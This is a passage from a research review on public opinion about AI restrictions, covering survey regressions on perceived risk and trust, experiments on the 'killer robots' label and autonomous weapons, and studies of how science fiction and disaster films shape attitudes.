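ban ≈ 0.59 × risk + 0.12 × government + 0.05 × companies − 0.16 × AI

In these equations, "government", "companies" and "AI" stand for trust in each, and all variables are in standard deviations. If two people are otherwise alike, the one whose perceived risk is a standard deviation higher should score about three quarters of a point higher on the seven-point scale for slowing AI, and almost a point higher on the scale for bans. Adding perceived risk to the equations raised the share of variation they explained from 28 to 46 percent for slowing AI and from 20 to 46 percent for bans.

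The simple correlations with perceived risk were 0.60 for slowing AI and 0.64 for bans, compared with 0.11 for regulation in the seven-country survey. The surveys differ in things such as country, year and the number of questions about risk, but the difference in policies probably matters a great deal too. An AI enthusiast can easily agree that AI "requires regulation", perhaps because clear rules would help people use it, but has little reason to want AI development banned.

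The risk scale combines four very different dangers. On average, people slightly disagreed that AI is likely to cause extinction (3.86 on the seven-point scale) but agreed that it may harm future generations (5.07). A single coefficient for all four can't show whether fear of extinction predicts support for bans better than worry about ordinary harm does.

### Trust in governments and companies

Bullock and colleagues conclude that people with more trust in the government favour regulation, but this holds only after statistical adjustment. Without adjustment, people who trusted governments more in connection with AI were less likely to support slowing AI (−0.28) or banning it (−0.20).

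The reason is that people who trust governments on AI also tend to trust AI companies (0.68) and AI itself (0.62), and people who trust either of these tend to oppose restrictions. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, also found that people who trust their government tend to be more positive about AI. Trust in government predicts more support for restrictions only when trust in AI companies and trust in AI are held constant.

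"Trust" may be the wrong word for what the government scale measured, because two of its three questions asked whether governments have the power to regulate AI and enforce the rules. When the researchers used only the plain trust question, the coefficients for the two kinds of measure fell from 0.16 and 0.12 to 0.08 each. People seem to support restrictions partly because they think governments could make them work.

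Trust in AI companies predicted less support for slowing AI and for bans. When the researchers added perceived risk to the statistical model, the coefficient for trust roughly halved for slowing AI, from −0.27 to −0.14, and was no longer distinguishable from zero for bans. Bullock and colleagues suggest that trusting companies matters for bans mainly because it makes AI seem less risky. The data fit that explanation, but they would fit equally well if people trusted the companies because they already considered AI safe.

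In the seven-country survey, trust in government and trust in technology firms didn't significantly predict whether people thought AI required regulation. But people who trusted their government had a stronger preference for rules written by governments, and people who trusted technology firms had a weaker one, although even they slightly preferred governments.

Relative trust may explain some of the differences between countries. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) cites a KPMG survey in which 86 percent of people in China, 70 percent in India and 45 percent in the UK were confident in their government's ability to regulate AI. Yet British participants in the conjoint preferred government rules to company rules, while Indian participants had no clear preference. Indians trusted technology companies considerably more than their government, so they could be confident in the government without preferring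 its rules.

Trust also depends on who is in power. Bullock and colleagues collected their data in 2023. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that by February 2026, Democrats had become more doubtful than Republicans about the US government's ability to regulate AI. The relationship between trust and support for restrictions could well have changed too.

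### Does seeing risk make people want restrictions?

Lundgren and Tallberg randomly assigned the features of the proposals, so their experiment shows that a safety purpose makes a proposal more popular. But they didn't assign people's views of AI's risks, so the experiment can't show that those views caused the preference for safety. Bullock and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't test causal relationships, although they list the hypothesis that perceived risks "increase" support for restrictions as "supported".

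A general dislike of AI, such as resentment over a threatened job, could lead someone to call AI a risk and support a ban without having any particular danger in mind. This is hard to rule out with Lundgren and Tallberg's risk question, which puts risk and opportunity at opposite ends of one scale and so measures something close to an overall opinion of AI. In the conjoint, the alternative to safety was more innovation in AI, which people who dislike AI would tend to reject anyway.

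In the American survey, all the risk and ban questions were also statements to agree or disagree with, and agreeing always meant more perceived risk or more support for a ban. Some people tend to agree with whatever they read, which would make the two scales look more closely related than they are. There is a small sign of this in the answers about regulation that slows AI. On a seven-point scale, people averaged 4.90 for supporting it and 3.40 for opposing it, when perfectly consistent answers would have put opposition at 3.10. The scale for slowing AI included that reversed question and the scale for bans had none, which may be part of the reason perceived risk predicted support for bans better than support for slowing AI.

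Dislike of AI and careless agreement probably don't fully explain the link between perceived risk and support for rules. Bullock and colleagues controlled for trust in chatbots, language models, robots and game-playing AI, a rough measure of how favourably people see the technology, and perceived risk still had by far the largest coefficient. In the conjoint, people chose between two proposals, so a habit of agreeing couldn't affect their answers, and those who saw more risk also had a stronger preference for safety.

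In *Understanding support for AI regulation*, 59.8 percent of people who considered current rules not strict enough strongly feared that AI is uncontrollable, compared with 28.7 percent of those who considered the rules appropriate. People may want stricter rules because they fear losing control, wanting stricter rules may make them more afraid, or they may have picked up both views from the same politicians and news sources.

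Experiments can help here, but the available ones test related claims. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) randomly assigned messages about AI's environmental effects to 2,142 Americans. Positive messages made people more optimistic about those effects and less supportive of regulation. This is good evidence that information about AI can change what people want governments to do. However, the messages were about the environment, not a catastrophe, and they may have worked by making people like AI more.

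*Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) reports an experiment in which 1,041 British adults took part, on the effects of using generative AI. Using it improved people's attitudes to the technology and didn't make them feel more at risk, but they still became more supportive of progressive social policy. Although these policies were not rules for AI, the result suggests that policy preferences can change even when perceived risk doesn't. A direct test of whether perceived risk affects the AI rules people want would have to raise perceived risk without also making people like AI less, and most alarming messages would probably do both.

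## The "killer robots" label and support for banning autonomous weapons

The effect of a name is much easier to test than the effect of an alarming message, because researchers can rename a technology without telling people anything new about its dangers. Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human input, suit such a test because campaigners for a treaty ban call them "killer robots", and a ban is a specific policy that people can support or oppose. In the most direct test so far, Americans opposed the weapons about equally under either name. Information about how the weapons would perform had much larger effects.

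### How campaigners adopted the phrase

In November 2012, Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity: The Case against Killer Robots*, which called for a treaty banning autonomous weapons. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, launched the following spring. Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, interviewed campaigners and attended their events for *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016). She cites two 2014 posts by the campaigner Mary Wareham, "Robocop Hits the Right Messages" and "Science Fiction May Become Reality with Killer Robots", so the campaign was evidently comfortable with the comparison to science fiction.

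Gregory McNeal, writing in *Forbes*, accused campaigners at Human Rights Watch of "using scare tactics to simplify and amplify messages" about a complex subject. A reader of Carpenter's blog posts had the opposite worry, that comic-book language like "killer robots" would make a serious issue easy to belittle. Carpenter answered that, judging by her conversations with campaigners, they had chosen the label mainly to attract the media, and that this seemed to have worked.

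### Two names for the same weapons

In 2013 Carpenter added two questions to a YouGov survey of 1,000 Americans, matched to the population on age, race, party and other characteristics. She published the main results in *How do Americans feel about fully autonomous weapons* (2013), on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva. Among respondents, 55 percent opposed fully autonomous weapons (nearly 40 percent strongly), 26 percent favoured them and 18 percent were not sure. A majority, 53 percent, supported the campaign for a ban. Military personnel, veterans and their families were more opposed than the general public, and active-duty troops were the most opposed.

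The survey also included a wording experiment, which Carpenter described in another post on Duck of Minerva. In the first question, half the participants read dry military language about weapons and half read about "lethal robots". In the second, half read about "a campaign to ban the use of fully autonomous weapons" and half about the "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots". The wording made almost no difference to either answer. Carpenter concluded that the machines themselves scare people, whatever they are called.

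For *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?* (2018), Kevin Young and Carpenter asked roughly 1,000 Americans which popular films and television shows they had seen, including several with killer robots. To test priming, they put these questions before the questions about weapons for half the sample and after them for the other half. They also varied the label for the weapons to test fictional framing. According to their summary for Good Authority, a political science site, neither the order nor the label had a significant effect on the sample as a whole, and statistical controls didn't change the result for the label.

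The 2013 and 2018 results may well come from one survey, since the samples are the same size and Young and Carpenter refer to an earlier "exploratory analysis" with the same finding. The two results therefore shouldn't count as independent tests.

The two wordings were also more alike than the dispute over scare tactics suggests. Carpenter describes one comparison as "lethal robots" versus "robotic weapons", so even the drier version seems to have mentioned robots. All participants were considering whether to let machines choose whom to kill, which is easy to picture without the word "killer". The phrase "killer robots" appeared only in the second question, after everyone had given an opinion of the weapons. The label might have a larger effect when it appears without an explanation, as in a headline.

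Polls that avoid the label have still found widespread opposition. In a 2018 poll, Ipsos asked about "lethal autonomous weapons systems" and explained that these would select and attack targets without human intervention. According to Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, 61 percent opposed using them in war and 22 percent supported it. In the United States, 52 percent opposed it and 24 percent supported it, which is close to Carpenter's result five years earlier.

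### How large an effect could the survey have missed?

A result of "no significant effect" is compatible with a small effect, and how small depends on the number of participants. Suppose that two groups of n people each read different names, and that a share p of each group opposes the weapons. The standard error of the difference between the groups, which measures how far chance alone typically moves it, is

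√(2 × p × (1 − p) / n)

With 500 people per group and opinion near 50 percent, the standard error of the difference between two groups is √(0.5 / 500), or about 3.2 percentage points. A measured difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors, about 6.2 points, to be significant at the usual 5 percent level.

But if the label really changed opposition by 6.2 points, the survey would detect the change only about half the time, because chance is as likely to lower the measured difference as to raise it. For the 80 percent chance of detection that researchers usually aim for, the true difference must be (1.96 + 0.84) × 3.2, or about 9 points.

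| True effect of the label | Chance of detecting it with 500 per group | People needed per group for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 16% | 4,360 |
| 5 points | 35% | 1,570 |
| 7 points | 60% | 800 |
| 9 points | 81% | 480 |

Carpenter reported that the differences she measured were within the survey's margin of error. That margin is about 3 points for a sample of 1,000, but about 6 points for a comparison between its two halves. If the "killer robots" label had raised opposition by 3 points in her sample, the true effect could plausibly have been anything from a 3-point fall to a 9-point rise.

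The survey provides enough evidence to reject the claim that the "killer robots" label created the opposition to autonomous weapons. Opposition exceeded support by 29 percentage points, far more than any label effect the survey could easily have missed. Smaller effects could still matter politically. Overall support for the ban campaign was 53 percent, so a 5-point effect would have meant about 55 or 56 percent support under the campaign's own name and 50 or 51 percent under the technical description. The survey also can't rule out that the label reduces support for the campaign by a few points, as people who find it silly would expect.

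A survey can't measure how much attention the label attracts, which was one effect the campaigners wanted, because everyone who takes part has to consider the weapons for at least a minute. If editors run articles because of the phrase that they would otherwise have turned down, it could raise the salience of autonomous weapons without changing what anyone thinks of them when asked. Carpenter thought the label had affected media coverage.

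### Science-fiction fans

Young and Carpenter found one exception to their null results. Only the most devoted science fiction viewers were more likely to oppose autonomous weapons, and their opposition was stronger if they answered the film questions first.

The first part of the finding is a correlation, and fans may differ from other people in age, politics or interest in technology. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing at random who watches a film. The second part is more informative because the researchers decided who answered the film questions first. A reminder might affect fans more simply because they remember more plots in which people lose control of their weapons than someone who saw one *Terminator* film years ago.

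However, an effect limited to a small part of the sample is difficult to measure. If a fifth of the participants were heavy viewers, each half of the sample would have included about 100 of them, and the survey could reliably detect only differences of about 20 points or more. Statistically significant effects in groups this small tend to be overestimates. The result needs to be replicated in a sample chosen to include many more heavy viewers.

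Carpenter's survey also asked people to explain their answers. Few mentioned science fiction, and most gave moral or tactical reasons. One exception was a person who was not sure about the weapons and wrote, "Sounds like too much room for error. Or the terminator in real life." Young and Carpenter take the responses as evidence that Americans have legitimate fears about the weapons themselves. That may be true, but people often don't know where their expectations come from. Someone who writes that machines make mistakes could have learned it from a film, the news or their own experience with faulty machines.

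### Does military usefulness change opinion?

In *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, Michael Horowitz (2016), then at the University of Pennsylvania, varied the context people were given rather than the label. Some participants answered a question about autonomous weapons without any context. By Carpenter's account, 48 percent of them opposed the weapons, 38 percent supported them and 15 percent were unsure. Other participants read scenarios that varied whether the weapons would protect US troops and whether they were more effective than the alternatives. Support rose when the weapons seemed more necessary.

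Under the Martens Clause, a provision in the law of war, people remain protected by "the dictates of public conscience" where no treaty covers a case. Human Rights Watch had argued that autonomous weapons might violate this clause. Horowitz wrote that it was too early to base this argument on public opposition, since the opposition depended on context.

On Duck of Minerva, Carpenter objected that his scenarios asked people to accept the advantages of the weapons as facts. None of them described robots that malfunctioned, killed civilians or made wars more likely, although people in her own survey had raised such worries. She compared the method to asking about torture after describing a ticking bomb and assuming that torture works. In her view, the public conscience concerns what people think is right, so researchers should ask a neutral question and then let people give their reasons. In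 her survey, most supporters wanted to protect their own country's forces, while opponents tended to cite moral principles. (She also wrote that 50 percent of Horowitz's participants remained strongly opposed after reading the favourable scenarios, which is hard to reconcile with 48 percent opposition in the group that read none.)

Horowitz replied that he had never claimed to measure the public conscience directly. He had tested whether opposition survived arguments that politicians and generals are likely to make. Some participants had read that the weapons were no more effective than others. He had left out scenarios in which they were worse, which he expected to increase opposition, because Carpenter had already shown that people opposed the weapons without any prompting. Answers to a neutral question can also overstate concern about autonomy, because someone who dislikes all weapons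 will oppose autonomous ones whether or not the autonomy bothers them.

In a longer version of the reply, *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016), Horowitz added that moral and practical reasons are hard to separate. One person may want to spare civilians because killing them is wrong, and another because their deaths make a war look illegitimate. Carpenter answered in the comments that she objected only to what he had inferred about the public conscience, not to survey experiments in general.

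Horowitz's results show that opinion can move, but the scenarios Carpenter wanted could well have moved it the other way. In a real debate people would hear both kinds of argument, so an experiment that presents mostly one side can't predict where opinion would settle. Horowitz also asked about the weapons, not about a treaty. Someone may want their own army to have a weapon that saves soldiers' lives and still prefer an agreement under which no army has it.

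### Accidents, responsibility and dignity

Three of the most common arguments for a ban are that autonomous weapons will hit the wrong people, that nobody will be responsible when they do, and that letting a machine decide to kill someone violates human dignity. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2024), in *Algorithmic Aversion?*, examined all three with 999 US citizens in June 2022. Participants read about a UN-mandated operation against a suspected insurgent training camp in Nigeria. They chose whether the commander should use a drone whose human pilot picks the target or an "autonomous drone" whose computer program does. The researchers varied what participants learned about the risk of mistaking civilians for insurgents.

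| Risk of mistaking civilians for insurgents | Odds ratio compared with the row above | Share choosing the autonomous drone |
|---|---|---|
| No information | – | 7% |
| Equal for both drones | 2.0 | about 13% |
| Somewhat higher for the piloted drone | 10.2 | about 61% |
| Much higher for the piloted drone | 1.2 (not significant) | about 66% |

The last three percentages are estimates from the odds ratios. The odds are the share of people who choose the autonomous drone divided by the share who don't, so 7 percent corresponds to odds of about 0.075. Multiplying by an odds ratio of 2.0 gives odds of 0.15, which is about 13 percent. The other rows use the same calculation.

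Support for the autonomous drone doubled when people learned that the risks were equal, which suggests that some had assumed it was more dangerous. This is supported by a separate survey of 300 people, who on average put the risk of misidentification at about 55 percent for the autonomous drone and 37 percent for the piloted one. But people who thought the two were equally risky still tended to prefer a human pilot, and roughly a third of those who read that the piloted drone was much more likely to kill civilians preferred one too. These people seem to object to more than the risk of accidents.

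Participants who read that officers in the chain of command would be held accountable for unlawful deaths chose the autonomous drone about as often as those who read that the risks were equal. In another survey of 1,037 people, 57 percent thought it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for deaths caused by an autonomous drone, but this belief didn't predict which drone respondents preferred.

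The evidence on dignity is weaker. A month after the experiment, the researchers asked 836 of the participants whether even terrorists should be treated with dignity, whether only humans should be allowed to kill humans, and whether an automated execution machine would violate prisoners' dignity more seriously. People who scored higher on these questions were less likely to have chosen the autonomous drone. But the question about who should be allowed to kill closely resembles the choice between the drones, so some correlation was almost guaranteed. In the survey of 1,037 people, which asked about dignity directly, 71 percent saw no difference between the two drones, although 41 percent thought it less ethical for a computer program to do the killing.

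Rosendorf and colleagues cite a 2020 Ipsos survey in which 66 percent of opponents said that autonomous weapons would cross a moral line, and only 42 percent worried about technical failures. In the experiment, however, most people chose the machine once it had a modest advantage in accuracy. Many people may sincerely hold the moral objection but give more weight to civilian lives, which is also a moral position.

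The starting figure of 7 percent comes from a forced choice between two drones, with no option to call off the strike, so it doesn't mean that 93 percent would ban the autonomous one. Rosendorf and colleagues infer that regulation could lose public support if the weapons become more accurate than humans. That is plausible, but they didn't ask participants about regulation.

The pattern also appears outside the United States. In *Mind over Metal*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues ran a similar experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. According to a summary by the Peace Research Center Prague, people in all four countries responded similarly to information about risk, and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. Support was higher in China than in the other three.

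Rosendorf and colleagues suggest that films about robots running amok may contribute to the belief that autonomous weapons are prone to accidents, but they didn't test this. If they are right, fiction could affect support for a ban by changing how risky people think the weapons are, whatever a survey calls them.

### Other military uses of AI

A weapon that kills without human approval is only one military use of AI. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries in January 2026 about six uses. These were lethal and non-lethal versions of AI that supports human decisions, acts with a human in the loop, or acts alone. In every country, people gave the least support to lethal force without human control.

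People who objected on principle to machines making life-and-death decisions were less supportive of that use, but no less supportive of military AI in general. The best predictor of general support was seeing AI as beneficial, followed by hawkish foreign policy views. A ban on weapons that choose their own targets could therefore be popular among people who don't object to software that recommends targets to an officer.

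Jungherr and colleagues found that people who see more risk in AI were more supportive of its military use, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. This seems to conflict with the American survey by Bullock and colleagues, in which perceived risk was the strongest predictor of support for banning advanced AI. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some people see military AI as a strategic necessity. A dangerous technology may seem even more dangerous if only the enemy has it. The finding is a correlation and the explanation is untested, but the result is a reason to doubt that making military AI sound more frightening will always increase support for restricting it.

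### The same films for and against regulation

*Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence* (Bode, Huelss and colleagues, 2024) asked about 500 people in each of four countries whether popular culture had influenced their views on regulating AI weapons. In India 57 percent said yes, as did 51 percent in the United States and 39 percent in France. In Japan 51 percent were unsure. When asked to explain how it had influenced them, people most often answered "I don't know" (42 percent in the United States and 76 percent in Japan). Many others said that AI needs regulation but didn't mention any fiction.

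About half of the Americans in Bode and colleagues' survey believed that fiction had influenced them, but reminding Americans of films had no overall effect in Young and Carpenter's experiment. Both results could be correct if years of films had already shaped everyone's answers. The survey figures may also be too high, because the question came straight after three others about stories of AI in war, which may have encouraged people to say yes. Bode and colleagues acknowledge that answering it required a lot of introspection.

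In all four countries, the most familiar and most influential story was one in which AI produces smarter weapons that can both attack people and protect them, rather than one about machines revolting. When people described their worries in their own words, they also mentioned malfunctions and humans who would use AI for bad purposes. Bode and colleagues conclude that the *Terminator* image may be less influential than many assume.

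Hopeful fiction can also lead people to want rules. A French participant complained that the military lobby was prepared to break the three laws of robotics, which the novelist Isaac Asimov invented to stop fictional robots from harming people. A Japanese participant favoured regulation because real AI might not work as flawlessly as it does in popular culture.

The *Terminator* films contain images that suit both sides of the debate over banning autonomous weapons. In the first, a machine hunts a woman, which suits a campaign against killer robots. In *Terminator 2*, a machine of the same model protects its human companions, obeys their orders and uses force with superhuman precision. The United States, which has opposed new international law on autonomous weapons, described the technology in much the same terms in its submissions to United Nations talks between 2014 and 2022, as a way to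 protect people from harm, carry out commanders' decisions and strike more accurately than humans can.

The resemblance doesn't show that American officials had the film in mind, and nobody has tested whether the image of a machine guardian persuades the public. But the promise of greater accuracy is the kind of information that led most people to choose the autonomous drone in Rosendorf and colleagues' experiment. Supporters of the weapons may therefore gain more from a believable claim that machines will spare civilians than campaigners gain from calling the weapons killer robots.

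## What films about robots, nuclear war and climate disaster do to viewers' opinions

A film can influence people in many more ways than a label like "killer robots" can. It gives viewers characters to care about, shows how a danger develops and usually shows what stops it. In experiments, stories on screen have given people a clearer idea of what robots could do and made them more willing to justify political violence. But surveys of science-fiction viewers have found no consistent relationship between how much people watch and how they feel about AI. Very little of this research measured views on particular AI policies.

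### A film about a helpful robot

In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues randomly assigned 56 students to watch one of two full-length science fiction films from 2012, only one of which is about a robot. In *Robot and Frank*, an ageing jewel thief with mild dementia befriends the robot that looks after him. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, journalists interview the inventor of a time machine. The students found the two films equally absorbing.

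Afterwards the students rated how clear an idea they had of robots that care for elderly people, how well such robots fitted their principles, and whether they would use one. They answered the same questions again online about 16 days later. The table shows how many points higher the group that saw the robot film scored on a five-point scale.

| Measure | Straight after the film | About 16 days later |
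|---|---|---|
| Clear idea of care robots | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Willingness to use one | 0.16 (not significant) | 0.12 (not significant) |

The film gave viewers a much clearer idea of care robots, and the effect had barely faded two weeks later. This is not very surprising, because one of the questions was whether students could name chores that a robot might do for an old person, and they had seen a robot do such chores in the film.

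Appel and colleagues argue that the film also made people more willing to use a robot, but indirectly. The film made the idea clearer (by 1.00), students with a clearer idea felt that robots fitted their principles better (0.38 per point), and those who felt this were more willing to use one (0.79 per point). Multiplying the three steps gives the indirect effect:

1.00 × 0.38 × 0.79 ≈ 0.30

This indirect effect is larger than the film's total effect on willingness (0.16), so something else about the film must have reduced willingness. Appel and colleagues suggest that understanding a technology better can also put people off it. The evidence for the indirect effect is weaker than it looks, because the researchers randomised only the film. Students who already liked robots would have said both that robots fitted their principles and that they would use one, whatever they had watched.

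The study included so few students that the film's true effect on willingness could plausibly be anything from a fall of a third of a point to a rise of almost two thirds of a point. The robot was also friendly, and Appel and colleagues acknowledge that a story about dangerous technology and human arrogance might have made views more negative.

In one earlier experiment, people who read a short story about a robot found the robot less eerie than people who read a leaflet about it. In another, people used information from fantastic stories to answer questions about the real world, but less often than information from realistic stories. Viewers may therefore keep some of what they see in science fiction separate from what they believe.

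### Menacing pictures and alarming words

*Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2021 experiment in which Bingaman and co-authors tested frightening images of AI. Some participants read that AI would bring social progress, and others that it would open a "Pandora's box" of dangers. They also saw pictures of either helpful robots or threatening AI such as Skynet, the computer system that tries to wipe out humanity in the *Terminator* films.

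In a 2021 experiment, support for AI was lowest among people who got an alarming text with menacing pictures, and highest among those who got a hopeful text with friendly ones. The effect of the pictures depended on the text. This may help explain why the name "killer robots" made so little difference in Carpenter's survey, which used the name without any argument about the dangers. But the experiment used still pictures and measured support for AI in general, so it doesn't show what a whole film would do.

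### Do people who watch more science fiction see AI differently?

In a 2015 survey of 1,541 Americans, Liang and Lee found that people who watched more science fiction were more afraid of autonomous robots and AI, even after allowing for demographic differences. *A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása* (Pintér, 2026), a Hungarian review of the research, describes the relationship as moderately strong. Surveys that asked about support for AI, rather than concerns such as fear, had different results.

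Brewer and colleagues interviewed 1,936 Americans in March 2020 and 1,205 of them again that autumn. They measured support for AI on a scale from 0 to 4 by averaging answers on developing AI, funding AI research with public money and, with the scoring reversed, banning AI. On average, people who watched more science fiction in March had not changed their minds by the autumn. Each step up a four-step scale of viewing went with a change of 0.02 points, well within what chance could produce.

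The researchers then let the relationship vary with how often people followed technology news and how often they talked about technology. The difference in later support for each step of viewing became

difference ≈ 0.02 + 0.06 × news − 0.09 × talk

"News" and "talk" each run from 0 (less than a few times a month) to 3 (nearly every day). Based on this equation, the table compares people who watch science fiction nearly every day with people who hardly watch it.

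| Follows technology news | Talks about technology | Difference in later support for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Rarely | Rarely | +0.06 |
| Nearly every day | Rarely | +0.60 |
| Rarely | Nearly every day | −0.75 |
| Nearly every day | Nearly every day | −0.21 |

For someone with average habits, the predicted difference in support between science fiction fans and people who don't watch the genre is about 0.04 points. Brewer and colleagues emphasise that among keen followers of technology news, fans were more than half a point more supportive. That figure applies to people who follow technology news nearly every day and hardly ever talk about technology, and there are presumably few of them. Adding these combined effects to the model, along with one for news and talk together, raised the share of variation it explained only from 48.5 to 49.3 percent.

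The researchers offer two explanations. News about AI was mostly positive at the time, so it may have led fans to take the friendly machines seriously and dismiss the threatening ones. People may talk more about the threatening machines because they make better stories. The survey didn't ask which films people had seen or what they said about them, so the researchers couldn't test either idea.

In the survey's first round, people also named the first thing that came to mind when they thought about AI. About 11 percent mentioned science fiction, most often the *Terminator* films. With other characteristics held constant, these people were no less supportive of AI than anyone else. The 13 percent who mentioned a danger, such as a takeover, surveillance or job losses, were 0.26 points less supportive.

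### More support and more worry

People who watch a lot of science fiction can be both keener on AI and more worried about it. *Artists or art thieves?* (Brewer, Cuddy and colleagues, 2024) reports a December 2022 survey of 1,035 Americans about AI image generators. Compared with people who rarely watched science fiction, frequent viewers scored 0.39 points higher on support for AI art and 0.21 points higher on the belief that image generators will take artists' jobs and steal their styles, both on scales from 0 to 4.

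Worry about artists and support for AI art were almost unrelated across the whole sample (a correlation of −0.05). Frequent viewers also held stronger opinions on both questions, though they may simply be people who have thought more about technology.

In an experiment within the survey, some people saw a real post by an artist who was "extremely concerned" about the new software. Seeing the post reduced support for AI art by an average of 0.28 points compared with seeing no post. The reduction was larger among people who watched more science fiction, even though they were more supportive of AI art. Perhaps the genre had prepared them to take such a warning seriously, or perhaps they cared more about the artists it often employs.

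How absorbed viewers feel may matter as well as how much they watch. In a February 2024 survey of 1,015 Americans, people who watched more science fiction were more supportive of two technologies that don't exist yet, uploading human minds to computers and making other planets habitable. Immersion accounted for nearly all of the relationship between viewing and support for making other planets habitable. But people who rarely watched were given an immersion score of zero, so the score partly measured how much people watched. The survey had no questions about AI or dangers, and its results don't show whether absorbed viewers adopt a film's fears.

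### People who think AI films are realistic

For *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (2022), Nader, Toprac and colleagues asked 1,222 Americans in spring 2020 where they got their information about AI and whether entertainment media portray it realistically. People who used entertainment as a source were no more likely than others to believe AI can take over the world. They were more likely to say it can replace human jobs and carry out surveillance, but so were people who got their information from the news.

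Opinions about realism were more closely related to beliefs. These percentages come from the paper's counts and leave out people who neither agreed nor disagreed that the portrayals are realistic.

| Belief | Finds AI on screen realistic | Finds it unrealistic |
|---|---|---|
| AI can take over the world | 24% | 19% |
| AI can replace human jobs | 54% | 69% |
| AI can run surveillance on people | 45% | 59% |
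| Optimistic about AI, among those with a clear view | 83% | 64% |

Even among people who find the portrayals realistic, more than twice as many chose job losses as chose a takeover. Nader and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they conclude that this group is more likely to see AI as an "apocalyptic robot" than as something that takes jobs. The five-point gap on takeover is also small enough to be chance when the two groups are compared directly, while the gaps on jobs and surveillance are not.

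Surprisingly, people who found AI on screen realistic were more optimistic about AI. They may have had helpful robots in mind, which respondents associated with AI even more often than killer robots. People's beliefs about AI could also easily affect which films they find realistic, since someone who already expects machines to take over has good reason to call *The Terminator* realistic.

### Why people's choice of films matters

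People choose what to watch, which weakens all these surveys, as it does Young and Carpenter's finding about heavy viewers and autonomous weapons. An engineer's love of technology may lead her both to enjoy science fiction and to support AI. Researchers can allow for age, education and politics, but not for every taste or worry that leads someone to a film.

Interviewing people twice lets researchers compare viewers and non-viewers who started with the same opinion. Even then, viewers may have changed their minds for another reason, such as a new job or what their friends were saying.

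Asking people how often they watch science fiction also lumps together *Star Trek*, which has an admirable android, and *The Terminator*. If *Star Trek* raised viewers' support for AI by half a point and *The Terminator* lowered it by half a point, a survey of people who had watched both equally would find no effect. The null result in the 2020 survey is therefore evidence against the idea that science fiction as a whole turns people against AI, but it doesn't show that individual films have no effect.

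Randomly assigning people to watch a film avoids the bias that arises when viewers choose for themselves, but it creates a smaller problem. The experiment measures the film's effect on everyone assigned to watch it, including people who would not have chosen to see it. Outside an experiment, a film mostly reaches people who want to see it, and many of them may already agree with it.

### *The Day After* and *The Day After Tomorrow*

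Films about other catastrophes offer a rough comparison. *The Day After*, a television film about people in and around Kansas City during a nuclear war, reached about 100 million Americans when ABC broadcast it in November 1983. An audience that large must have included people who weren't already campaigning against nuclear weapons.

*Before and After The Day After* (Adams et al., 1986) compared interviews from just before and just after the broadcast of *The Day After* and found hardly any change in Americans' opinions on nuclear policy. When people say that the film worked, they often mean its effect on Ronald Reagan, who wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". A film can matter by influencing a president without changing public opinion, so Reagan's reaction doesn't show that a frightening film creates popular support for a policy.

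*The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), in which sudden climate change freezes much of the northern hemisphere, had clearer effects on concern. Leiserowitz (2004), in *Before and After The Day After Tomorrow*, found that Americans who had seen the film worried more about global warming than those who had not, and considered it a higher national priority. Since viewers had chosen to see the film, some of the difference probably existed beforehand.

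In *Does Tomorrow Ever Come?*, Lowe and co-authors (2006) questioned British filmgoers before and after they watched a climate disaster film. Afterwards, viewers were more concerned about climate change and other environmental risks, but thought climate change was less likely to cause extreme events. Perhaps the film was so exaggerated that it made the real predictions seem like fiction too. An AI film could similarly leave people more uneasy about AI but less convinced that a catastrophe could happen.

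One explanation for the reputation of *The Day After* is that its audience already had memories of bombed cities. Older viewers had lived through the Second World War, and younger ones had seen photographs of Hiroshima. Nobody has such memories of an AI catastrophe, so on this view an AI film would have less effect.

The studies give this argument little support. It is meant to explain a change in public opinion on nuclear policy, but Adams and co-authors found no such change. *The Day After Tomorrow* increased concern even though viewers had seen only floods and storms on the news, never an ice age arriving within days. Familiar images might even reduce a film's effect, because people who already dread nuclear war can't become much more afraid of it. A proper test would compare viewers of the same film who did and didn't have such memories. Comparing the two films can't settle the question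 because they differ in too many other ways, including the politics of their time.

### Dystopian fiction and political violence

The best evidence that a story can change political attitudes comes from fiction about oppressive governments. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (Jones and Paris, 2018) reports three experiments with 272 American adults and more than 700 people of college age. In Good Authority, Jones and Paris describe how they tried to rule out other explanations one at a time.

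In the first experiment, some participants read an extract from *The Hunger Games* or *Divergent*, two novels in which young people rebel against a cruel elite, and then watched scenes from the film version. Others read and watched nothing. Both stories made people about eight percentage points more likely to say that violent protest and armed rebellion could be justified, and that violence is sometimes necessary for justice.

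Violence alone might have caused this, so the second experiment added a group that watched violent scenes from the *Fast and the Furious* films, which are about car chases rather than tyranny. Those scenes had no significant effect, while the dystopian story had about the same effect as before.

The third experiment compared the dystopian fiction with real news reports and footage of the 2013 and 2014 protests in Thailand, including tear gas, water cannons and bloody injuries. The news had little effect on attitudes. People who got the fiction were seven to eight points more willing to justify violence than those who got the news.

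Jones and Paris conclude that the story changes attitudes through its central lesson, that ordinary people can and should fight an unjust system. The car-chase result supports this conclusion. The comparison with the news is harder to interpret, because *The Hunger Games* has a heroine whom viewers know well and villains who are plainly guilty, whereas most young Americans probably knew little about Thai politics. A news report with an equally sympathetic central character might have had a larger effect.

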